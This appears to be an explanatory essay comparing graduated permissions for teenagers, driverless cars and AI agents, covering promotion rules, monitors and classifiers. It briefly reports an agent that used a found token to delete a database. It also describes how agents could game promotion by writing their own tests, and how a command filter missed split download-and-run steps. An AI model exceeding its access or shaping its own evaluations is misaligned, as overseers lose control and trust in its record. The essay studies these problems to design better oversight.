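Arkansas abolished its work permit for children under 16 in 2023. The permit had required proof of age, a description of the job and its hours, and a parent's consent. Supporters argued that families should not need the government's permission for a teenager's first job, and pointed out that the limits on hours and hazardous work would remain. Critics replied that the permit ensured that somebody checked the child's age and that the employer and parents learned of those limits before work began. Arkansas also raised its penalties for violations that year, moving from checks before work starts to punishment afterwards.

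The change may also expose careful employers to liability. Arkansas was still on the federal list of states with acceptable certificates in August 2026, but businesses there no longer routinely receive a certificate that would protect them if a child falsely claimed to be 14.

By mid-June 2026, lawmakers in at least 13 states had introduced bills that year to weaken child labour protections, and four states had enacted such bills. Oregon instead wrote the federal limits on hours, as they stood in January 2026, into state law, so children there will keep those limits even if the federal government relaxes its own. GAO found that differences between state and federal rules confuse employers, who must follow the federal rule wherever it is stricter. The Department's inspector general also listed this confusion as an obstacle, according to Safety+Health's *Child labor investigations face 'resource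 constraints'*.

Michigan kept its permits but changed how employers obtain them. Littler's *Michigan Launches New Online Youth Employment Permit System* (2026) describes a central online system that the state labour department was due to open on October 2, 2026. Schools had previously issued the permits. A central system could save employers paperwork, which answers part of the case for abolishing permits. It could also help the Department, which is short of good leads, by showing inspectors which businesses employ minors and for what work.

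Evidence that permits reduce violations is harder to find. Comparing states with and without permits reveals little, because recorded violations depend on how many investigators work in each state and where they look. States that keep permits may also enforce their other rules more strictly. A better test would compare violations before and after a change such as Arkansas's, while inspections stayed about the same.

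The PSSI case is only weak evidence against permits. Ten of the 102 children worked at two plants in Arkansas while the state still required permits, but most of the children whose ages the Department published were 16 or 17, too old to need one. Those who posed as adults would not have applied at any age. Permits seem more likely to prevent the common violations in shops and restaurants, where employers know they are hiring a minor but may not know the permitted hours. They can do much less when both the family and the employer want to pass a child off as an adult.

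## Restricted permits for driverless cars

In October 2015, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan asked whether a self-driving car should earn its licence in stages, as American teenagers do. Theirs is the earliest well-documented attempt to apply young people's graduated permissions to machines. They concluded that gaining experience in stages would not help a car, but that a licence limited to certain conditions could make sense. California now licenses driverless cars in stages, and Cruise and Waymo have both lost permissions they had earned.

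### How teenagers earn a full licence

Graduated driver licensing usually has three stages. A learner may drive only with a licensed adult in the car. An intermediate licence holder may drive unsupervised, but not when the risk is higher, such as late at night or with several young passengers. A full licence removes these limits. Safe Home Alabama's *Graduated Driver Licensing* recommends twelve months for the first stage and six for the second. Every state adopted some version between 1996 and 2011, according to NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011).

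McKnight's *Elements of Graduated Licensing* describes several ways the stages could prevent crashes. They keep novices away from the most dangerous driving and let them learn basic skills before harder ones. If a state lifts the restrictions only for drivers with a clean record, novices also have a reason to drive carefully. But McKnight doubted the value of some restrictions, such as barring novices from expressways, which are the safest roads per mile.

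*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed fatal crashes nationwide from 1986 to 2007. Graduated licensing programs were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. The increase would outweigh the reduction if 18-year-olds normally had more than about 2.2 times as many fatal crashes as 16-year-olds. Stricter laws appear to protect the youngest drivers better. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found that 15- to 17-year-olds had 30% lower fatal crash rates under laws rated good than under laws rated poor.

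The increase at 18 has at least two possible causes. Some teenagers may have driven less at 16 and 17, and so had less practice when the restrictions ended. Others may have waited until 18 to start driving, because some states let adult beginners skip the intermediate stage.

Masten and his colleagues counted crashes per person, not per mile driven, so part of the drop at 16 may mean that fewer 16-year-olds were driving. The figures do not show how much of the benefit comes from learning and how much from staying off dangerous roads. The difference matters for driverless cars because a restriction can keep a car off dangerous roads whether or not the car learns anything.

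### Why stages might not suit a car

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, start from the idea that easy driving prepares a novice for harder driving. They then test it on three situations that are hard for novices:

- **Phones.** A novice needs full attention for steering and braking until these become automatic. A computer has no such shortage of attention, even on its first mile.
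- **Night.** Driving by day does not improve a car's performance in the dark, which depends on sensors that work in low light.
- **Bad weather.** Practice in sunshine will not by itself make a car better in snow.

They conclude that a car "either has the hardware and software" for a situation or lacks them, and that it cannot gain them by driving in other conditions.

A restricted licence could still be useful if a manufacturer chose to limit its cars to certain conditions. Sivak and Schoettle imagine a company that is confident in its cars except at night and in snow. The cars would take a test covering all other conditions and receive a provisional licence that excluded those two conditions. After the company improved the hardware or software, the updated car would have to pass an unrestricted test to get a full licence.

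Sivak and Schoettle wanted a test partly because manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability as people do. They were also sceptical of mileage alone as evidence of ability. Google's cars had covered 1.2 million miles, but all the driving Google had publicly disclosed was around Mountain View, California, and Austin, Texas, where it had made detailed maps. Another self-driving car had made a 3,400-mile trip across the country, but a person had driven 34 of those miles, and Sivak and Schoettle wanted to know what had been difficult about them.

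### Cars that learn from a fleet

Driving software now improves with data from the road, which seems to contradict the claim that cars don't benefit from experience. Sivak and Schoettle mention machine learning only in an aside, calling it consistent with their argument. They are right about hardware, since driving in daylight doesn't improve a car's night camera.

Sivak and Schoettle's argument is weaker for software. Easy driving can prepare a fleet for hard driving, because engineers can train a new version on recordings from thousands of daytime trips, and whatever helps it recognise cyclists at noon may also help at dusk. But the improvement comes in an update, and under their scheme the updated car would need a new test before it could drive in more conditions. The examiner should repeat the old tests too, because an update can make a car worse at something it used to do well, which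 seldom happens when a teenager learns a new driving skill.

A car may handle a situation correctly most of the time, so the claim that it either has an ability or lacks it is also too simple. Suppose a car fails to detect one road work zone in a hundred. It would pass an exam containing twenty work zones about 82% of the time, yet a fleet that met a thousand work zones a day would drive into ten of them. Finding a fault like this takes a lot of driving, preferably with a person ready to take the wheel. A supervised stage therefore helps the regulator find out how often the car fails, even if the car learns nothing from it.

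### California's permits and Cruise's first limits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit, which roughly match a teenager's three stages:

| Stage | Teenager | Driverless car in California |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | A licensed adult in the car | Testing on any public road with a safety driver |
| Restricted | Alone, with limits on night driving or passengers | Testing without a driver, in an approved area and conditions |
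| Full | No special limits | Commercial use, still in an approved area and conditions |

The first stage is a permit to test with a safety driver. Thirty companies, including Tesla, held one in March 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025).

Unlike a teenager, a driverless car in commercial use never outgrows its special restrictions. Its permit applies only within its "operational design domain", the places and conditions in which the car may drive itself. The company itself identifies these limits, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, so they can differ greatly between companies. In February 2022, with a safety driver present, Cruise could carry passengers only at night and at up to 30 mph, while Waymo could carry them at any hour and at up to 65 mph (CPUC, 2022). The CPUC, the California Public Utilities Commission, regulates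 passenger services and requires its own permit in addition to the DMV's.

In June 2022, Cruise received California's first permit to charge for rides without a driver. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) describes a fleet of up to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph. The cars could not operate in heavy rain or fog, cross active railway crossings or use lanes with light rail.

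Graduated licensing often bars teenagers from driving late at night, whereas Cruise could operate only then. Late hours are especially dangerous for young people partly because of drinking and poor visibility. For Cruise's cars, the CPUC cared more about the lighter traffic. The limits reduced the number of people and vehicles a faulty car could hit. This reasoning did not depend on the cars learning anything at night that would help them by day.

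Cruise needed the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated safety plan before it changed the hours, area, types of road, speed range or weather conditions in which its cars operated. Cruise and seven of its supporters objected to this requirement. Adding cars did not automatically require approval, although transport officials from four cities had asked for it to. This left a large gap, because a rare fault causes ten times as many accidents in a fleet of 300 as in a fleet of 30 if each car drives the same distance.

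The CPUC admitted that it could not say whether driverless cars made the roads safer overall. Driverless and supervised cars in its pilot programs had covered fewer than two million miles with passengers, and Cruise accounted for fewer than 20,000 of them. A taxi drivers' group wanted the CPUC to wait for more data, but the CPUC's rules set no minimum mileage. Strict limits on where and when the cars could drive made this lack of evidence easier to accept.

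Cruise soon asked to expand its service to all of San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph, according to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*. The CPUC authorised wider driverless service for both Cruise and Waymo in August 2023.

### The suspension of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

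Cruise's representatives met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. By the DMV's account, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

The order's first ground was that Cruise's cars were not safe for the public, because the attempt to pull over increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, which made it harder for the DMV to judge whether the cars were safe. The DMV had to rely on recordings that Cruise controlled, much as Britain's factory inspectors relied on attendance registers filled in by the mill owner's staff. A company that buys an AI agent is in a similar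 position if only the vendor keeps the logs.

The accident happened half an hour before paid rides could have started that night under Cruise's 2022 permit. But the earlier limits would not have fixed the fault. Someone could also have knocked a pedestrian in front of the car at eleven o'clock, and the car might have dragged her in the same way. Pulling over after a collision is normally cautious. Limits on hours, speed and weather could make such an accident rarer, but neither they nor an ordinary road test would be likely to reveal that the car might pull over with a person underneath it.

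The suspension stopped both Cruise's commercial service and its driverless testing. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says that Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the company was in effect back at the supervised stage. The suspension had no set end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would remain in force in the meantime. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

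### The rules adopted in 2026

California adopted much more detailed rules on April 28, 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial use. It must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a structured, evidence-based argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

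Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car drives 50,000 miles without a given kind of failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 17,000 miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fatal crashes among human drivers are thousands of times rarer than that. It also matters where the car drives, as Sivak and Schoettle pointed out about Google, because 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads are almost no evidence of how it will handle freeway work zones. Companies that give software agents more permissions based on past performance face the same problem.

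The new rules also make it easier to act on smaller failures. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without suspending its permit. Since July, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. An operator of AI agents could use a similar order to withdraw every agent from one system at once.

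California also ended its ban on heavy driverless vehicles. In August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). For now, the trucks must have a safety driver (Dnistran, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*).

### Waymo's loss of the freeways

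Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025. By June 2026 it had filed a federal recall report covering 3,871 driving systems. The software could miss a work zone, or give priority to another hazard, and continue through the zone at freeway speed. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April and a May 18 episode in which seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars, unlike the mistakes of a bad teenage driver, which endanger the people near one car.

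Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and resumed them in late July, after saying it had updated the software and made other improvements. On November 5, three of its cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another appeared to try to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

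Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. This requirement is close to the retest after an update that Sivak and Schoettle recommended. The failures in November suggest that the DMV should have required convincing evidence in July. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, and its driverless cars still operate on ordinary streets. It has also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

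In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports the company's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also points out that nobody was hurt in the recent incidents on Route 101. But a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be unfit for one kind of road. Waymo's averages come mostly from ordinary driving, so they give little information about rare situations such as work zones, where the road crew is most at risk.

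Because of the ban, riders now take longer trips on surface streets. McKnight says freeways are the safest roads per mile for human drivers. If the same is true for Waymo's cars, the ban protects road crews but may increase the danger to passengers and pedestrians. The Department of Labor faced a similar choice over whether to let teenagers operate patient lifts, since a ban could lead them to lift patients by hand.

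In August, Nevada approved three companies to run paid driverless services in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and capped the size of each fleet, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla received the highest cap, although it had told shareholders that its cars in the Bay Area still needed safety drivers, according to IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026). In California, CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo as the only company with an active permit for commercial driverless rides.

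| Company | State | Permission in the second half of 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | California | Paid driverless rides | No freeways since November 11 |
| Zoox | California | Driverless pilot rides | No fares |
| Tesla | California | Testing | Safety driver |
| Aurora, Kodiak | California | Truck testing | Safety driver |
| Tesla | Nevada | Paid driverless rides | 5,000 cars in the first year |
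| Waymo, Aviari | Nevada | Paid driverless rides | 1,000 cars each |

### A driving exam for machines

In March 2026, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues revived the idea of a driver's licence for machines in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, published in *Science Robotics*. They propose that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. They may be right about trust, since most adults have taken a driving test and know roughly what a pass means, while few could judge a manufacturer's safety argument.

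But people could trust such an exam too much. A human driving test can be short because the examiner takes many abilities for granted. Sivak and Schoettle observed that no American state tests whether a driver can recognise a flooded road or a fallen power line, presumably because people already can. A machine might park perfectly and still drive into a flooded road. Passing the test is fairly good evidence that a person has the abilities it leaves out, but it may not be for a machine.

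The examiner would also have to decide what counts as good driving. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether, to pass, a car should obey traffic law or break it when sensible drivers would, such as to merge safely onto a freeway where everyone is speeding. An examiner can overlook a small lapse by one human driver, but approving software that makes the same lapse would allow every car in the fleet to repeat it.

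## AI agents promoted and demoted by track record

Several designs published in 2026 would promote an AI agent to a wider permission tier after a run of good work and demote it to a narrower one after mistakes. California does something similar with driverless cars. Driverless cars only drive, but a single software agent may answer emails, pay invoices and edit databases, so designers first need a scale that covers all these tasks.

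### Five levels named for the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it work without the user. It gives the example of a user asking the same agent, at each of five levels of autonomy, to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
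|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential step |
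| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read the log or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same in all five rows. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a limited one do arithmetic in the background all day.

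ExxonMobil makes a similar distinction between what an AI system can do and what it may do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Separating Capability from Permission* that the company rates each on a five-point scale, and that a system's permission rating can't exceed its capability rating. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this alone, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt other data. Another system is only allowed to advise the engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

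Both systems operate one level below their capability because ExxonMobil considered the possible harm and whether someone could reverse it, rather than the systems' track records. The hazardous occupations orders similarly classify machines regardless of how well a particular teenager handles them.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a documented argument that it operates at or below a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and, if satisfied, certify a maximum level for that agent when used with a particular set of tools in a particular setting.

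To find an agent's autonomy level, a tester could first run it alone on a set of tasks. If it missed the target score, a person would help a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeded. The least help it needed would determine its level. This test makes the level depend partly on capability, though the two were meant to be separate. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would fail the first round and could receive a low level, even though it would still act without asking anyone when deployed.

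The certifying bodies could be government agencies, non-profits or companies. A company that charged developers for each certificate would have much the same incentive as the factory surgeons who earned sixpence for each child they certified.

### The Digital Apprentice: promotion skill by skill

A scale of levels does not tell anyone when an agent should move up. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, supply rules for this. Their agent holds a separate tier for each skill, so good work on drafting letters would not qualify it to issue refunds. It begins by only observing a professional at work. After a set number of sessions, a person can admit it to the first of three working tiers:

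- **Sandbox:** it produces isolated drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- **Draft:** it prepares outputs for real use, and a person approves each one before it has any outside effect.
- **Autonomous:** it acts independently under continuous monitoring, and a person intervenes only in exceptional cases.

Promotion between these tiers depends mainly on the correction rate, which Weber and Taneja calculate over a window of consecutive outputs for one skill:

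correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in the window

The agent moves up only if it meets every condition that applies:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The rate is also at or below a fixed ceiling.
- If a validated automatic scorer is available, a set share of the outputs reaches a minimum quality score.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

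Suppose each window contains 50 outputs and the ceiling is 5%. An agent that needs 10, 7, 4 and then 2 corrections has rates of 20%, 14%, 8% and 4%, so it meets the first two conditions. An agent that needs no corrections in any of the four windows fails the first condition because its rate never falls. Read literally, the rule therefore holds back an agent that was excellent from the start. Requiring the rate to be "no higher" than before would solve this.

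The system automatically moves a skill down a tier when the correction rate exceeds a separate threshold, or when the agent's work becomes too unlike what it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. Age bands have no equivalent, since a minor never moves back to a younger band.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, also makes demotion easier than promotion. It recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but any team member can trigger a demotion without formal approval. This makes sense when a needless demotion wastes only some staff time and a late one lets the damage continue.

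The correction rate is less informative at the top tier of the Digital Apprentice, where people look mainly at exceptions and may make fewer corrections only because they read fewer outputs. The automatic quality checks then have to catch most of any decline in quality.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of an agent's answers and did not test any of these promotion rules. Each condition used 40 to 60 prompts, and a second AI model judged the answers. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after they added guidance drawn from a professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, then returned to 0.957 after a change of technique. They report no confidence intervals, and the scores predate any human check.

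### Amazon's five scores and four tiers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published a more detailed design in August 2026. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a single score from 0 to 100 for each agent, calculated over its latest 50 actions from five measures:

| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completed its tasks correctly |
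| Safety | 20% | Whether it kept to its boundaries and permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Whether its use of tools stayed predictable |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasoned before acting and respected the guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoided needless retries and waste |

The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Range | Score needed for promotion into it | Permissions |
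|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | – | Read and list only |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, its score must rise five points above the bottom of the next tier and stay there for the whole 50-action window. It loses that tier only if its score drops to the bottom of the tier's range. Without this margin, an agent whose score wavered between 70 and 72 would keep gaining and losing permissions.

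A weighted average can hide a serious weakness. An agent that scores 95 on everything except safety, where it scores 60, has an average of 88:

(0.80 × 95) + (0.20 × 60) = 76 + 12 = 88

That is well inside the trusted range. Even with a safety score of zero, the same agent would average 76, just enough for promotion to T3. AWS therefore sets a minimum safety score and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its average. AWS does not specify this minimum, although it matters more here than the weights. A minimum of 70 would demote the agent that scored 60 on safety, while a minimum of 50 would leave it trusted.

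Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, avoid the problem by keeping the results separate. In their draft scheme for banks, each agent has a profile listing what it may do and the evidence for its reliability. Failing a required safety minimum blocks the profile, even if the agent does well on average.

AWS enforces the tiers outside the agent. A gateway between the agent and its tools hides the tools that the agent's tier doesn't allow and checks every call, so a demoted agent cannot simply ignore its demotion. The PocketOS agent faced no such check when it found a token that let it delete the database.

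Agents can also delegate work to one another. If a T1 agent could ask a T4 agent to delete a file, its own tier would barely restrict it. Under the AWS rule, a delegated action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. Shops don't need such a strict rule, because an adult can judge whether a 15-year-old's request to slice some ham is sensible. The rule is reasonable for agents that may carry out any instruction they receive.

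### How many clean actions are enough?

An AWS agent's score covers only 50 actions, which is little evidence about serious but uncommon failures. If an agent fails each action independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 50 actions, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. So 50 actions without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

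If an agent completes *n* actions without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Its operator therefore needs about 3,000 failure-free actions to show that it fails less than once in 1,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that, by the same method, certifying a program to one failure in a billion takes roughly three billion runs.

Three months after the Digital Apprentice, its designers applied this arithmetic to promotion in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026). They criticise the common rule of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ten trials are a weak test, since even an agent that fails one time in four would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The 25.9% figure is not the probability that the agent's next action will fail.

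They also calculate how much human work is needed if every rejection sends the agent back to zero. The last row of the table extends their formulas to a failure rate of one in 1,000.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean actions needed in a row | Average approvals before an agent at that rate gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |
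| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 19,000 |

The right-hand column is pessimistic for a good agent. Under a rule that accepts a 10% failure rate, an agent that fails 1% of the time would need only about 34 approvals on average to get 29 in a row without a failure.

An agent that fails 20% of the time would also pass eventually if it kept trying, since it would produce 29 clean actions in a row after about 3,200 approvals on average. The 95% confidence applies to one fixed set of trials, not to the best run in a long history. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses confidence limits that stay valid however often someone checks the results, though they require more trials.

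Small failure rates also add up. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time will make about five mistakes in 1,000 unattended actions. If a company uses the 95% standard for 100 permissions, it could wrongly grant about five of them. Taneja and Weber suggest starting with the number of failures the operator could accept over a period such as a quarter, then working back to the evidence needed.

### Few corrections may mean a careless reviewer

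If a reviewer stops reading, they make no corrections and the agent's record looks perfect. Weber and Taneja admit this weakness and recommend checking reviewers periodically with seeded cases, such as outputs that contain a known error.

These checks can also be used to adjust an agent's recorded error rate. If a reviewer corrects 2% of an agent's outputs but catches only half of the planted errors, the true error rate is probably closer to 4%. If promotion requires an error rate of 3% or less, the agent should not be promoted. This estimate assumes that real errors are about as easy to spot as planted ones, but the subtle errors that matter most may be harder to spot.

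Hsu and colleagues go further and let reviewers' behaviour decide the agent's tier, so that the tier reflects how much supervision the agent actually gets. They would measure how long reviewers take to approve proposals, how often they edit or reject them, and how many planted errors they catch. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the bank must move the agent up a tier, to the one where an agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

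AWS also plants test cases, but they check the agent and not its reviewer. The rate at which people reject an agent's proposals also caps its safety score, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. This is a sensible use of human judgment when the reviewer is paying attention, but a reviewer who approves everything never triggers the cap.

Even a careful reviewer can distort the record. Taneja and Weber point out that the record shows how often the agent fails under review, but promotion removes that review. They know of no way to work out from the record alone how often the agent would fail without it. Their objection is weaker when every rejection resets the count, because the agent's bad proposals then count against it. It is stronger when reviewers quietly fix small faults, give the agent hints beforehand or keep the awkward jobs for themselves.

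### Easy tasks and rare dangers

Promotion rules often rely on evidence from easier work than they permit. A T1 agent in the AWS design can only read and list, so its record contains no writing, yet a good score allows it to write. The Digital Apprentice handles this better because the agent practises the actual skill in a sandbox before its output can affect anyone.

The gap is wider for dangerous tasks. A thousand clean restarts of a web server are almost no evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords of a live system, just as driving by day did not prepare Sivak and Schoettle's car for night. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping deletion, credential changes and policy changes as separate decisions, even after a person has approved a whole deployment plan.

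An agent may also do dangerous tasks too rarely to build a track record. An agent that restores a database from backup once a month would take 250 years to do it 3,000 times. Rehearsals on a copy of the database would produce evidence much faster, provided the copy is realistic and the agent treats it like the original.

Taneja and Weber exclude some actions from promotion. Of their 33 classes of action, 13 always need approval or remain blocked, including destructive commands, access to credentials and changes to live systems. They argue that a clean record does not make an unrecoverable action recoverable. Similarly, a hazardous occupations order bars a 17-year-old from driving a forklift, however good their work record.

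Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, turn this into a general principle. They accept that performance may affect an agent's authority, but only if there is also "a bound that no performance can move". The user sets this ceiling at the start, and only the user can raise it. However much authority the agent's record later appears to justify, the agent gets no more than the ceiling allows. Zhang and Zhang want this partly because an agent may produce the evidence used to judge it. For example, a coding agent that writes the tests it has to pass has some control over its own promotion.

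A fixed ceiling will block some agents from work they could have done safely. It also depends on software that recognises forbidden actions. Taneja and Weber tested their software on commands they had rewritten without changing the effect. It recognised every command hidden inside another, but it missed all three cases in which the agent would download a program in one step and run it in a later one, because it examined each command separately.

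### When a model update breaks the record

An AI agent can keep its name and permissions after its developer replaces the model that made nearly all its decisions. Its track record then describes a different system, whereas a teenager with two years of safe driving is still the same person the next day.

Designers disagree about how much of an agent's record should still count after the agent or its setting changes. In Feng and colleagues' proposal, a change to the model, prompts, tools or setting can invalidate the agent's certificate. The developer then has to renew it, with a quicker review for minor updates. Hsu and colleagues would normally void an agent's profile after a model change that could alter the behaviour already tested. A material change to a platform shared by many agents would void all their profiles at once.

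Zhang and Zhang argue that the user should decide in advance which kinds of change leave a permission in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent's next action looks harmless. A new task counts as a change, such as moving from editing code to publishing it, because the consequences differ even when the agent is the same.

An agent's surroundings can change too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain market conditions. If the market is then severely disrupted, the old results may be genuine but no longer apply, so the system could lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval. Shajari has tested the idea only in simulated trading.

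Other designs rely on retesting. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants autonomy separately for each class of task and repeats earlier tests. It automatically demotes the agent if, for example, a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. AWS tests every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the new version. But AWS does not specify whether a version that passes keeps the previous version's tier.

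Voiding an agent's whole record whenever its model is updated is safer but may make the top tiers unreachable. If a tier requires 3,000 relevant actions, an agent that performs 100 a day needs a month to qualify. With monthly updates, it would lose its record just as it qualified. Retesting takes only hours, but an agent that passes 300 test cases without a failure could still fail 1% of the time, and the result applies only to situations like those in the test. A sensible compromise would be to let a retested agent keep its permissions for reversible actions but require it to rebuild its record for irreversible ones.

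### Evidence from systems in use

The strongest claims from a working system come from cloud computing. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works for Microsoft Azure Networking, describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. The agents have five trust levels, from giving advice to revising their own procedures. To be promoted, they must meet thresholds over a minimum period on five measures, including how often they succeed and how often people override them. Too many failures in one category of incident lead to automatic demotion for that category, and a general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice.

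Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They made unnecessary repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. These results suggest that a company can run graduated permissions at scale. They are weaker evidence that the promotion rules work, because Malik does not give the thresholds or the number of incidents, promotions and demotions. It would be especially useful to know how often the system had to demote agents it had earlier promoted. Another problem is that an agent at the highest trust level can rewrite its procedures, which changes the system that built up the track record.

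A more cautious example is *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a public service whose agents write and repair scientific computing jobs. It has three permission levels (assist, approve and autopilot), and its developers have not yet moved any class of action to autopilot. An agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders. It needs approval to submit a job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where it might change its own permission settings.

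In one case, an agent helped reproduce the Event Horizon Telescope's images of a black hole. The first two runs failed. The agent found that three software packages were missing, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the work. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

Despite such successes, the developers want evidence that an agent can reliably resubmit repaired jobs without human correction before they promote it to doing so unattended. They therefore use the service to ask users, after a failed job has run again, whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. So far, most of the users have been the developers themselves and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

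## Claude Code: permission by type of action, and how well human approval works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sets permissions by type of action and takes no account of the agent's track record. A copy that has run 10,000 commands without a mistake faces the same checks on the next one as a copy installed this morning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering paper from March 2026, describes three tiers:

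| Action | In auto mode | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files and searching text | Runs at once | It changes nothing |
| Editing files inside the project | Runs at once | The user can review and undo it |
| Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, files elsewhere | A classifier decides | The harm may be hard to undo |

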